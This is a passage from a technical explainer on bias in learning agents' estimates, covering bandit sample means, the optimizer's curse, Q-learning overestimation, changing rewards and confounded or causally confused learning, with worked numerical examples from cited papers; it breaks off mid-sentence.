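Denrell calls this underestimation, but the comparison is with the average option, not the learner's own. In this example, a Bayesian learner's own option is equally likely to be better or worse than the learner believes. This holds only if the learner has the right prior, which it may not have in a new environment.

### Several options competing for trials

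Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result for algorithms that divide their trials among several options. Their theorem has two conditions. The first, Exploit, is that if the algorithm would choose an option with its current average, it would also choose it with a higher one, given the same number of trials and the same data on the other options. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Options, is that an option the algorithm doesn't choose has no influence on which of the others it picks.

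If both conditions hold, then for every option k and any fixed number of rounds T,

E[average reward of k after T rounds] ≤ μₖ

where μₖ is the option's true mean. The two sides are equal only if the number of trials of k does not depend on k's own results. With two options, Exploit is enough. The greedy and ε-greedy algorithms meet both conditions, as does lil' UCB, a relative of UCB1. Nie and colleagues extend the result to Thompson sampling.

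Arms A and B from the greedy example, with success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, show that both averages can be too low at once. Suppose the greedy algorithm runs for three rounds and breaks ties in favor of A. If A succeeds on its first try, it always gets the third round, and its expected average is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. If A fails, it gets another try only if B also fails, and its expected average is then 0.35. Otherwise it stays at 0. In total, A's expected average is

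0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.6475

This is 0.0525 below the true rate. B's expected average is 0.4625, which is 0.0375 too low. The better arm has the larger bias here, so the apparent gap between the arms is also slightly too small.

Nie and colleagues also measured the bias in simulations. With two options whose means were 1 and 0.75 and whose rewards had a standard deviation of 1, the greedy algorithm's bias was −0.29 after 8 rounds and still −0.2 after 1,000, because the algorithm had permanently stopped sampling some options. The ε-greedy algorithm's bias was −0.25 after 8 rounds but practically disappeared in long runs.

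One way to remove the bias is to take two samples at every choice, use the first to decide what to try next, and use only the second to estimate the mean. The second samples don't influence later choices, so their average is unbiased. But this leaves half the data out of the estimate, which in the short experiments made the mean squared error up to 35% larger than that of the plain average.

Nie and colleagues propose a method that instead corrects for how the algorithm made its choices. It removed at least 82% of the bias in the same short experiments, but it requires knowing the choice rule and adding some randomness to the choices. Both methods change how the algorithm collects data, so they cannot remove bias from data already collected.

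### Stopping early and reporting the winner

The theorem assumes that the analyst fixes the option and the number of rounds in advance. In practice, people often stop an experiment when the results look good and then report the option that did best. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, argue that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper therefore misleads practitioners. They prove that stopping early on good results and choosing the best-looking option each bias the sample mean upward if nothing else depends on the data.

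For a single option chosen in advance, they express the bias as

bias = −Cov(μ̂, N) / E[N]

where μ̂ is the option's final average and N is the number of times the learner sampled it. The bias is negative if high averages tend to come with many samples, as in the hot stove effect. It is positive if high averages tend to come with few samples, which is typical of experiments that stop on good news.

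Suppose a developer runs a tool with a true success rate of 0.5 until it first succeeds, and then calculates its success rate. Half of the time, the first run succeeds and the tool scores 100%. A quarter of the time, it scores 50% after two runs, and an eighth of the time it scores 33% after three. The expected score is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + … ≈ 0.69

Nobody selected which tool to run or left out any results. The stopping rule alone adds 0.19 to the estimate.

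Shin and colleagues consider a tester who alternates between two options and stops as soon as the first has a large enough lead. The first option's average is then biased upward and the second's downward, so the test exaggerates the difference. They confirmed this in 10,000 simulated experiments with two equal options and another 10,000 in which the first option was better.

Real procedures often combine several of these effects, which makes the net direction of the bias hard to guess. lil' UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm, samples promising arms more often, stops once one arm has enough samples relative to all the others combined, and reports that arm. Its sampling pushes the reported arm's average down, while its stopping rule and final choice push it up. Shin and colleagues prove that the upward effects outweigh the downward one for any number of arms and any settings of the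 algorithm. The reported arm is therefore likely to earn less in use than it averaged in the experiment.

This is consistent with the theorem of Nie and colleagues. The arm that looks best at the end of a run usually looks better than it is, but different arms look best in different runs. An arm's sample mean can be too high in the runs where it looks best and still be too low on average across all runs.

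A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), shows that bias also comes from reading an arm's average at a round chosen after the fact, such as the round in which it peaked. It also proves that an average approaches the true mean if the number of samples in it grows without limit. Growth in the expected number is not enough, because a learner can still settle permanently on another option and never correct its estimate.

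### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value biases that estimate upward, even if the learner samples all options equally often. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples. Suppose several options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the expected value of the highest one is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

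A two-step proof shows that this bias is never negative. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher than that option's. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error, which is zero on average.

The bias is greatest when all options are equally good, because the choice then depends only on errors in the estimates. It shrinks as the true values move further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern held.

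Errors that the options share also reduce the bias. If two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, then with independent errors the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always have the same error, this falls to 50% and the bias disappears.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior and choosing the option with the highest resulting value, which removes the bias. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know where to get the prior.

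### How Q-learning passes the error backward

In tasks with many steps, this error can spread from one estimate to others. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, gives each action a in each state s a value estimate Q(s, a) that covers later rewards as well as the immediate one. After an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

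The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the new state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each update moves the estimate toward the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). This target tends to be too high because it contains the highest of several uncertain estimates. The estimate for the earlier action then becomes too high as well, and is later used in the targets for the actions before it.

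Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the size of this effect. They consider agents that store their estimates in an approximator such as a neural network, which generalizes across similar situations and so gets individual values slightly wrong. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, one update overestimates the target by an average of

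γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this is about 0.067γ. If the best action's value is high enough that its error range does not overlap with the others, there is no overestimation.

Overestimation changes an agent's choices only when it raises some estimates more than others. When the goal is distant, the agent has to choose between states whose true values differ only slightly, and uneven overestimation can put them in the wrong order. Under their worst-case assumptions, with a reward of 1 at the goal and five actions per state, Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail on paths of 60 steps unless ε is below 0.00943. In their simulations of a robot steering around an obstacle, one type of network often produced values too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

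Chance rewards can have the same effect without a neural network. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulated a roulette player who could choose among 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. With a step size that shrank more slowly, the values were still between $9.58 and $9.64, so an agent that acted on either set of estimates would keep gambling.

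Lack of exploration cannot explain the error, because every round updated all 171 actions. The error became large because each target is computed from other estimates, so overestimates accumulate. With van Hasselt's discount factor of 0.95, if the maximum is too high by b at every step, the estimates eventually become too high by 0.95b + 0.95²b + …, or 19b.

### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

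Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates that learn from separate experiences. The agent uses the first set to pick the action that looks best, and the second to value it. An action that looks good in the first set through luck has no special reason to look good in the second. In Double Q-learning, the agent picks one of the two sets at random for each update. If it picks set A, it finds the action a\* with the highest value in the next state according to A, and then updates A with B's value for that action:

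Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α(r + γ · Q_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a))

Updates to B swap the roles. The agent can still use both sets to decide what to do.

This method can underestimate the maximum value instead. Suppose the two actions in a state are worth 0.7 and 0.5, and set A's estimates rank the wrong one higher 20% of the time. Set B's estimates are unbiased, so the expected result is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, slightly below the correct maximum of 0.7. Van Hasselt proves that such a double estimator is never too high on average, and that it is unbiased if all the options are equally good. In the roulette simulation, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not significantly underestimate them.

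Researchers are still working on overestimation. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes it as pervasive and studies Deep Double Q-learning, which applies van Hasselt's idea to deep neural networks. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) addresses methods in which one network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor tends to favor actions whose values the critic overestimates, much as taking a maximum does.

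A common remedy is to train several critics and lower the target where they disagree. Özalp instead uses a single critic that predicts both a mean μ and a spread σ for each value. Apart from a term that encourages varied actions, the target is

r + γ(μ − βσ)

where β determines how cautious the estimate is. The method also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the networks during training, and layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside them on a similar scale. Its results on standard benchmarks were competitive with those of leading methods, at a lower computing cost.

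Caution can bring back the hot stove effect. Several critics are likely to disagree most about actions that the agent has rarely tried. If the agent lowers its value estimates for these actions because of that disagreement, it will try them even less and may never correct an estimate that is too low. Özalp similarly objects to penalizing actions for a lack of data, because an agent should explore unfamiliar actions. Özalp's method instead penalizes spread that is meant to capture randomness in the targets, but this makes the agent avoid risk.

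### Picking the best of ten agents

The same arithmetic applies when people or programs choose between versions of an agent. Suppose a developer writes ten variants of an agent's instructions, tests each on 20 tasks, and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that every variant actually succeeds on half of all tasks, and that the results are independent.

The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 0.112. The best of ten scores is about 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the winner's expected score is

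0.5 + 1.54 × 0.112 ≈ 0.67

An exact calculation also gives 0.67. There is about a 45% chance that at least one variant will score 70% or more. With 80 tasks per variant, the winner's expected score would still be about 0.59.

Choosing the winner does no harm here, because all the variants are equally good. But the false belief that the winner is better than the rest can affect later decisions. If the developer uses 0.67 as the score to beat, a new variant must succeed on at least 14 of 20 tasks. A variant with a true success rate of 0.6 would be a real improvement, but it has only a one-in-four chance of succeeding on that many.

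Testing the winner again on fresh tasks gives an unbiased score, for the same reason that van Hasselt's second set of estimates does. The developer has to use the new score alone, because averaging it with the old one would keep part of the bias.

The table shows the direction of the average error in each case.

| How the estimate arises | Direction of bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More samples after good results | Too low | −0.141 for a true mean of 0 |
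| More samples after bad results | Too high | +0.141 with the sample sizes reversed |
| Bayesian learner with the right prior, more samples after good results | None on average | 53.4% of beliefs below zero, against 50% of options |
| Greedy choice between two arms, fixed number of rounds | Too low for both | 0.6475 for a true 0.7 and 0.4625 for a true 0.5 |
| Stopping at the first success | Too high | 0.69 for a true 0.5 |
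| Stopping when one option leads another | Too high for the leader, too low for the other | Exaggerated difference |
| Average of the arm that lil' UCB reports as best | Too high | Lower reward in use than in the experiment |
| Highest of ten equal estimates | Too high | 1.54 standard deviations |
| Q-learning target | Too high, or none if one action is clearly best | Losing roulette bets valued at over $20 |
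| Double estimator | Too low, or none if all options are equal | 0.66 for a true maximum of 0.7 |
| Best of ten equal agent variants on 20 tasks each | Too high | 0.67 for a true 0.5 |

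## Theory of rewards that change over time

Lock-in and sampling bias can arise even if each option's average reward never changes. If it does change, the learner also has to set how quickly it gives less weight to old results. If it does this slowly, chance rewards affect its estimates less, but it may keep choosing an option that is no longer the best. Doing it faster helps the learner follow real changes but makes its estimates more sensitive to chance.

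The constant-step update from the export example, Q ← Q + α(r − Q), makes this dilemma easy to see because α alone sets the speed of forgetting. Each later run of a tool multiplies the weight of that tool's earlier rewards by 1 − α. When α = 1, the estimate equals the last reward, which leads to the win-stay, lose-shift behavior that some people show.

### How much luck stays in the estimate

Suppose a tool's rewards are independent, with a fixed mean and a variance of σ². The new estimate is (1 − α)Q + αr, the sum of two independent parts. If V is the variance of the old estimate, the variance of the new one is

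(1 − α)²V + α²σ²

After many runs the variance stops changing. Setting this expression equal to V and solving gives

V = σ²α / (2 − α)

The average of n rewards has a variance of σ²/n, so the constant-step estimate is as noisy as an average of (2 − α)/α rewards. For α = 0.1, that is 19 rewards, even after the agent has run the tool a million times.

If the tool succeeds half of the time, σ² is 0.25 and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.115. If an agent keeps running two identical tools, their estimates will differ by more than 0.1 slightly over half of the time, and which estimate is higher will keep changing although neither tool has changed.

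### How long the estimate lags behind a change

A smaller α reduces this noise but slows the response to real changes. If a tool's mean reward jumps to a new value, the expected error after k more runs is (1 − α)ᵏ times the size of the jump.

Suppose tool A's success rate drops from 90% to 30%, while tool B's stays at 60%. The agent's estimate for A has to fall halfway to the new rate, to 60%, before B looks better. The table shows how long this takes on average, along with the noise in the estimate for a tool that succeeds half the time.

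| Step size | Standard deviation of the estimate | Runs to get halfway to a new value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 69 |
| 1/n (plain average), after 1,000 runs | 0.016 | 1,000 |

The plain average is the most accurate estimate as long as nothing changes, but the longer a tool's record, the more slowly its average reflects a change. An agent that has used tool A successfully for years would take years to give it up.

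### The best step size

The best compromise depends on how fast the world changes compared with how noisy the rewards are. Suppose the true mean takes a small random step before each run, with variance v. The mean squared error of the estimate then settles at

σ²α / (2 − α) + v(1 − α)² / (α(2 − α))

The first term comes from luck and grows with α. The second comes from lag and shrinks as α grows. Writing q for the ratio v/σ², the total is smallest when

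α² + qα − q = 0

For small q, the best α is close to √q. For example, if the variance of the drift is a hundredth of the variance of the noise, the best α is about 0.095.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, also settles on this step size, after taking larger steps while its estimate of the mean is still uncertain. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, explain that the filter is statistically optimal if the drift and the noise are both normally distributed and the learner knows their variances.

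The formula can also be used to find how much change a given α is suited to. For a tool that succeeds about half of the time, α = 0.1 is right if the success rate typically changes by about 5 percentage points per run, and α = 0.01 is right if it changes by about half a point. These figures are approximate because a success rate cannot drift below 0 or above 1. Few tools are likely to change fast enough for α = 0.1 to be right.

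### Telling change from luck

A learner rarely knows how fast its environment drifts or how noisy its rewards are. Piray and Daw point out that the two are easy to confuse because both make rewards more variable, even though a learner should respond to drift with a larger step size and to noise with a smaller one.

The order of the rewards helps to separate drift from noise. Drift makes consecutive rewards resemble each other, because a tool that is unreliable today will probably be unreliable tomorrow. Noise weakens that resemblance. Piray and Daw built a model that estimates both from the rewards alone. In their simulations, it raised its step size when drift increased and lowered it when noise increased.

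They also argue that a learner that fails to recognize noise will mistake it for change and learn too fast, which they suggest happens in anxiety disorders. A single failure provides no sequence of outcomes for telling noise from change, so language models that treat one failure as a lasting fault have to rely on prior assumptions or other information.

### Reading change into random sequences

People often behave as if they expect change where there is none. *Sequential effects* (Yu and Cohen, 2008) reanalyzed an experiment in which six people pressed one button for a small "o" and another for a large "O". The order was random, but people responded fastest when a symbol continued a run of repetitions and slowest when it broke one. Runs of alternating symbols had a similar effect. Both effects were as strong in the last 720 trials as in the first 840, so people had not learned to ignore the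 runs.

Yu and Cohen explain this with their dynamic belief model. The modeled learner estimates the probability that the next symbol will repeat the last one. It assumes that this probability stays the same from one trial to the next with probability ρ, and otherwise takes a new random value from a fixed prior distribution. Before each trial its belief is therefore

ρ · (belief after the previous trial) + (1 − ρ) · (prior)

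After the trial, the learner updates this belief with Bayes' rule. Because the learner mixes the prior back in on every trial, old evidence gradually loses influence. With ρ = 1, the learner treats the world as fixed and keeps accumulating evidence without discounting it.

The value that best matched people's responses was ρ = 0.77, which implies a change about once every four trials. With this value and a uniform prior, four repetitions in a row typically raise the predicted chance of a fifth to about 70%, however long the experiment has been running. The same four repetitions would move a learner with ρ = 1 that has seen 1,000 evenly split trials only from 50% to 50.2%.

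The model closely resembles a constant-step update. Yu and Cohen show that each new prediction is approximately

⅔ρ · (old prediction) + ⅓ρ · (latest outcome) + (1 − ρ) · ½

where the outcome is 1 for a repetition and 0 for an alternation. At ρ = 0.77 the latest outcome has a weight of about 26%, so streaks have a large influence.

The same pattern appears when people choose between options for reward. In *Altered Statistical Learning and Decision-Making in Methamphetamine Dependence* (Harlé, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), 32 people played 20 games of 16 choices between two arms. The success rates were fixed within each game, but the players' choices best matched a belief that the rates changed about every 2.5 trials. This held for both the 16 people with methamphetamine dependence and the 16 without.

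Guo and Yu (2018), in *Why so gloomy?*, found a similar result with 107 students and four arms, where the students' choices implied that they expected reward rates to change every three or four trials. On average, the dynamic belief model gave a probability of 41.8% to the arm a student chose, compared with 40.4% for a constant-step learner, 38.6% for a model that assumes fixed reward rates, and 25% for guessing. The small gap between the dynamic belief model and the constant-step learner suggests that the choices are better evidence of fast forgetting than of any specific belief about change.

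### Faulty reasoning or a wrong assumption

Yu and Cohen call this behavior suboptimal in their experiment but appropriate in environments that change. They suggest that truly random sequences may be rare in nature, where conditions tend to persist for a while and then shift. If so, a learner that expects change is reasoning correctly from an assumption that is wrong in the laboratory.

The assumption is also hard to unlearn, because random sequences contain streaks that look like temporary changes. Yu and Cohen simulated a learner that adjusted ρ from experience, and it needed about 50,000 trials of a random sequence to learn that earlier trials did not predict later ones.

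Wrongly assuming that reward rates change may reduce a learner's earnings only a little. The students in Guo and Yu's study earned only slightly less than the best possible strategy would have. In simulations, learners that made this mistake could earn almost as much as learners that correctly assumed fixed rates, if both chose arms with a probability that rose with the arms' estimated value. This required a suitably low prior expectation of reward, and the students' expectations were not quite low enough.

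A belief in change may not fully explain sequential effects. Yu and Cohen cite evidence that the effects persist even when experimenters tell people that the order is random, although people may not believe them. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) derives similar effects from the mental effort that inference takes. In one of its models, people favor beliefs that make the world look more predictable than it is.

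If people reason soundly but misjudge how often their world changes, they need a better estimate of that rate, rather than more careful reasoning, to correct the resulting false belief.

### Bandits whose best arm changes

A learner that chooses its own actions also has to decide how often to recheck the options it has dropped. To study this, researchers measure the learner's regret against a player who always picks the best arm in each round, so the standard changes along with the rewards.

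*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyzes two versions of UCB1 that discount or discard old rewards. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of all past rewards by a number slightly below 1 in every round. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds. Both also calculate the exploration bonus from this discounted or windowed data, so the bonus for a neglected arm grows as its old results lose weight or leave the window.

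With a window of τ rounds and C changes in T rounds, sliding-window UCB plays an inferior arm at most on the order of

(T log τ)/τ + Cτ

times, plus a smaller term. The first part is the cost of forgetting, because the algorithm has to test inferior arms again in each new window. The second is the cost of remembering, because outdated rewards can mislead it for up to τ rounds after each change. The best window is proportional to √(T log T / C), which keeps regret to the order of √(CT log T). Choosing it requires knowing roughly how many changes to expect.

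Garivier and Moulines also simulated three arms over 10,000 rounds. The first two had success rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The third had a rate of 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it rose to 0.9. Ordinary UCB1 quickly found the improved arm but took a very long time to return to the first arm afterwards. An average built up over 2,000 rounds at 0.9 takes another 8,000 rounds at 0.4 to fall to 0.5. Both forgetting versions adapted much faster.

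Other results cover gradual change, measured by V, the sum over all T rounds of the largest change in any arm's mean from one round to the next. For K arms, the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee is on the order of (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). According to *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021), the regret bound for discounted UCB is larger by a factor of log T because discounting never completely removes old data.

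A third approach is to keep all data until a statistical test detects a change, then start again. Zhang (2026) notes in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that the guarantees for many such methods require changes to be large enough or far enough apart to detect. Some newer algorithms come close to the best possible regret without these conditions and without knowing how much change to expect.

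### When an abandoned arm improves

A learner's rewards fall if the arm it is using gets worse, but it receives no data showing that an arm it has abandoned has improved. A constant step size does not help, because it reduces the weight of old rewards only when a new reward from that arm arrives.

Garivier and Moulines prove that there is a trade-off between regret in a steady world and regret in a changing one. If a policy has an expected regret of R over T rounds in a steady world, there is a changing world in which its regret is at least of the order of T/R. The less a policy explores, the longer a previously inferior arm can be the best without the policy detecting the change. UCB1's regret in a steady world grows only like log T, so its regret in some changing worlds is at least of the order of T/log T. No policy can keep both regrets below the order of √T.

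Zhang shows that the problem remains even without noise. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0.3 but may switch to 0.7 at an unknown time. A single try after the switch reveals it. If the learner tries the second arm in 1% of rounds, it loses 20 units of reward over 10,000 rounds in which nothing changes. If the arm does improve, about 100 rounds pass before the learner tries it again, which loses another 20. Trying the arm in only 0.1% of rounds reduces the first loss to 2 but raises the second to about 200.

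Zhang proves that no policy can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. The proof that some policy achieves it assumes that the learner knows the possible rewards and that at most one arm will improve.

Zhang also calculates how noise and change together limit what a learner can achieve. If S is the sum over all rounds of the largest reward variance of any arm, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee is, up to a logarithmic factor,

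min{T, K + √(KS) + (KSVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) · min(V, √V)}

This holds for algorithms that are given upper limits on S and V in advance. Without noise, S is 0 and the two middle terms disappear. The last term remains because the learner still has to check for hidden improvements.

Checking becomes harder if the learner cannot see the result of every run, for example because someone has to inspect each exported file. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that can observe only H rewards in T rounds. Their algorithm does not need to know how much the world changes, and its regret is near the lowest possible, on the order of

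(KV)^(1/3) · T / H^(1/3)

apart from logarithmic factors. Seeing one result in eight instead of all of them therefore doubles the bound.

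## Theory of correlations mistaken for causes

A learner with unlimited data, stable rewards and exact averages can still be wrong about what its actions do, as with tool B's 88% success rate in the operator's log. The correlation between action and reward is real, but the learner mistakes it for an effect of the action.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from airline pricing. Fares and ticket sales both rise during the holidays because more people want to travel. A learner that has only past sales data may conclude that higher fares increase sales, and raise fares all year.

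Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call observing an action "seeing" and imposing it "doing", and add a third level, "imagining". For the airline, imagining means asking how many tickets would have sold last Friday at a lower fare, given what happened at the actual fare. Answering questions about doing or imagining from passive data requires further assumptions.

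### A casino with two win rates

Bandit problems can contain the same trap. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half of the time. Together, these two factors determine which machine a gambler chooses, although the gamblers don't know this. The casino does know, and it sets the win rates accordingly:

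| Gambler | Lights | Natural choice | Win rate on M1 | Win rate on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

An observer on the casino floor sees only gamblers who chose their own machines. Those who play M1 come equally often from the first and last rows, so they win (10% + 20%)/2 = 15% of the time, and those who play M2 also win 15% of the time. A state inspector assigns gamblers to machines by coin toss, which gives all four rows equal weight. Each machine then pays out (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%)/4 = 30% of the time. The law in this example requires 30%, so the casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

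Standard bandit algorithms, including ε-greedy, UCB1 and Thompson sampling, did no better here than choosing between the machines by coin toss. They correctly estimate a 30% win rate for each machine, but a gambler can do better by also considering which machine they were about to play. Someone about to play M1 would win (50% + 40%)/2 = 45% of the time by switching to M2, and someone about to play M2 would win equally often by switching to M1.

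A gambler can work this out without knowing anything about drinking or lights. The coin toss sends two equally large groups to M2: people who would have chosen it anyway, who win 15% of the time, and people who would have chosen M1. If x is the win rate of the second group, then

0.30 = ½ · 0.15 + ½ · x

so x is 0.45. This calculation uses data from both seeing and doing to answer a question about imagining. It works for two machines. With more, the learner generally has to randomize separately among gamblers who share the same inclination.

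Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 rounds of 1,000 plays each and measured regret, the reward lost relative to a player who knows the hidden factors. Ordinary Thompson sampling lost about 150 units of reward per round. A version that treated the gambler's inclination as context lost 11, and one that also started with the win rates from the casino floor lost about 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ordinary version's regret grows linearly, so it keeps losing reward at the same rate however long it plays.

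A second set of payoffs produces an outright false belief. On the casino floor, people who play M1 win 40% of the time and people who play M2 win 15%. When a coin toss decides which machine each person plays, M2 is slightly better, with a win rate of 37.5% against 35% for M1. M1 looks better on the floor only because the gamblers drawn to it would do well on either machine. They win 40% on M1 and would win 60% on M2, while the gamblers drawn to M2 win 15% there and would win 30% on M1. The longer a learner watches these gamblers, the more certain it will be that M1 is the better machine.

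### When a learner's own choices solve the problem

Choosing actions by coin toss prevents confounding because no hidden factor can influence how the coin lands. Bandit algorithms get much the same protection without randomizing if the hidden state is drawn independently in every round. Their choices depend on past rewards, which then contain no information about the current hidden state.

This protection fails if the hidden state persists. Suppose tools A and B are now equally good, each succeeding in 90% of runs on days when the network is fast and in 30% on days when it is slow. Half of all days are slow, but the agent cannot tell which. It has two jobs a day, always starts with tool A, and switches to tool B for the second job only if the first one failed.

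Seven out of eight first failures happen on slow days, so tool B gets most of its runs on slow days. In the long run, tool A succeeds in about 66% of its runs and tool B in 37.5%. More data will not correct the agent's estimates, even though it chose every action itself. If it tossed a coin to choose the tool for the second job, both rates would approach 60%.

A learner that cannot experiment needs another source of variation unrelated to the hidden factor. Shao discusses instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the action. Fuel costs are an example, because they change fares but not how many people want to travel. If sales fall after fuel costs push fares up, the learner can attribute the drop to the higher fares. This assumes that fuel costs affect sales in no other way, and Shao warns that real datasets may not satisfy such assumptions.

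### Learning from a player who sees more

Data logged from an excellent player can still mislead a learner. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave learners data from a strong trained agent playing 12 Atari games. The player saw the whole screen, but the learners saw it with some areas masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The player tended to hit the ball toward the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so center shots looked better to the learners than they are.

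Their method, Causal-DQN, modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network. Instead of estimating an action's value, it estimates a lower bound that holds whatever the hidden factor is:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) · (usual target) + P(not x | s) · (a + γ · worst next value)

P(x | s) is how often the player chose action x in situation s, and a is the lowest possible reward. When the player chose another action, the log contains no evidence about the reward x would have earned, so the method assumes the lowest reward, a.

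In the log, the operator used each tool for half of the files. If a failure earns a reward of 0, the method's lower bounds are 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for tool B and 0.5 × 0.836 ≈ 0.42 for tool A. Both bounds are valid, since the true success rates are 0.6 for tool B and 0.9 for tool A, but they rank the worse tool first. The method keeps a learner from overestimating an action's reward, but it doesn't always identify the better action.

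In the Atari games, however, it worked very well. The table shows average scores after a million training steps, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the player the learners watched scores 1. Li and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds.

| Learner | Source of data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-DQN | The player's games | 1.04 |
| DQN | The player's games | 0.10 |
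| DQN with added memory | The player's games | 0.09 |
| DQN | Its own games on the masked screen | 0.13 |

Causal-DQN beat the player in 7 of the 12 games despite seeing less of the screen. In Pong it won by 21 points on average, the largest possible margin, while the standard DQN lost by almost as much.

The learner in the last row usually began to improve after about three million steps, so its result does not show that learning from one's own actions fails. The comparison between the first two rows is more informative, but confounding may not explain all of the difference. Assuming the worst about actions that the player rarely took also keeps a learner close to what the player did, which can help with logged data even if nothing is hidden.

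### Copying the brake light

A learner can also confuse cause and effect when all the relevant information is visible. Behavioral cloning trains a model to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly. When the model drives, it never brakes, because it waits for a light that comes on only after braking. An identical model trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

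*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) writes the difference as two probabilities:

Light seen: P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

Light imposed: P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

Rewiring the brake light to stay on would not make the driver brake more often. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as the confounder, because it causes both the driver to brake and the light to come on.

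To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of five simulated tasks. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them, even though the extra information should have made the tasks easier.

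Testing a network on new demonstrations does not reveal the problem. In Pong, the network that saw previous actions predicted the expert's moves in new demonstrations more accurately but scored fewer points when it played. These demonstrations came from the same expert, so the misleading cue still predicted the expert's moves.

de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A model that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not, with a prediction error of 0.834 against 0.989. But it covered only 54% of the distance and had almost twice as many collisions on average (6.49 against 3.38), although collision counts varied widely.

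Their remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets to see which inputs lead to higher rewards. This identified the true causes within tens of attempts in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and in Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops. The method depends on separating the inputs first. It did significantly worse when the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed causes with irrelevant cues.

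### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. It can also act, by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that acting this way can lead the model to draw false conclusions from its own choices, and calls these conclusions delusions.

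In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is, so it correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, although the real probability is 1/2.

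The error is in how the model updates its beliefs. If θ is the hidden location of the prize, a is the chosen box and o is what the model finds, the two updates are:

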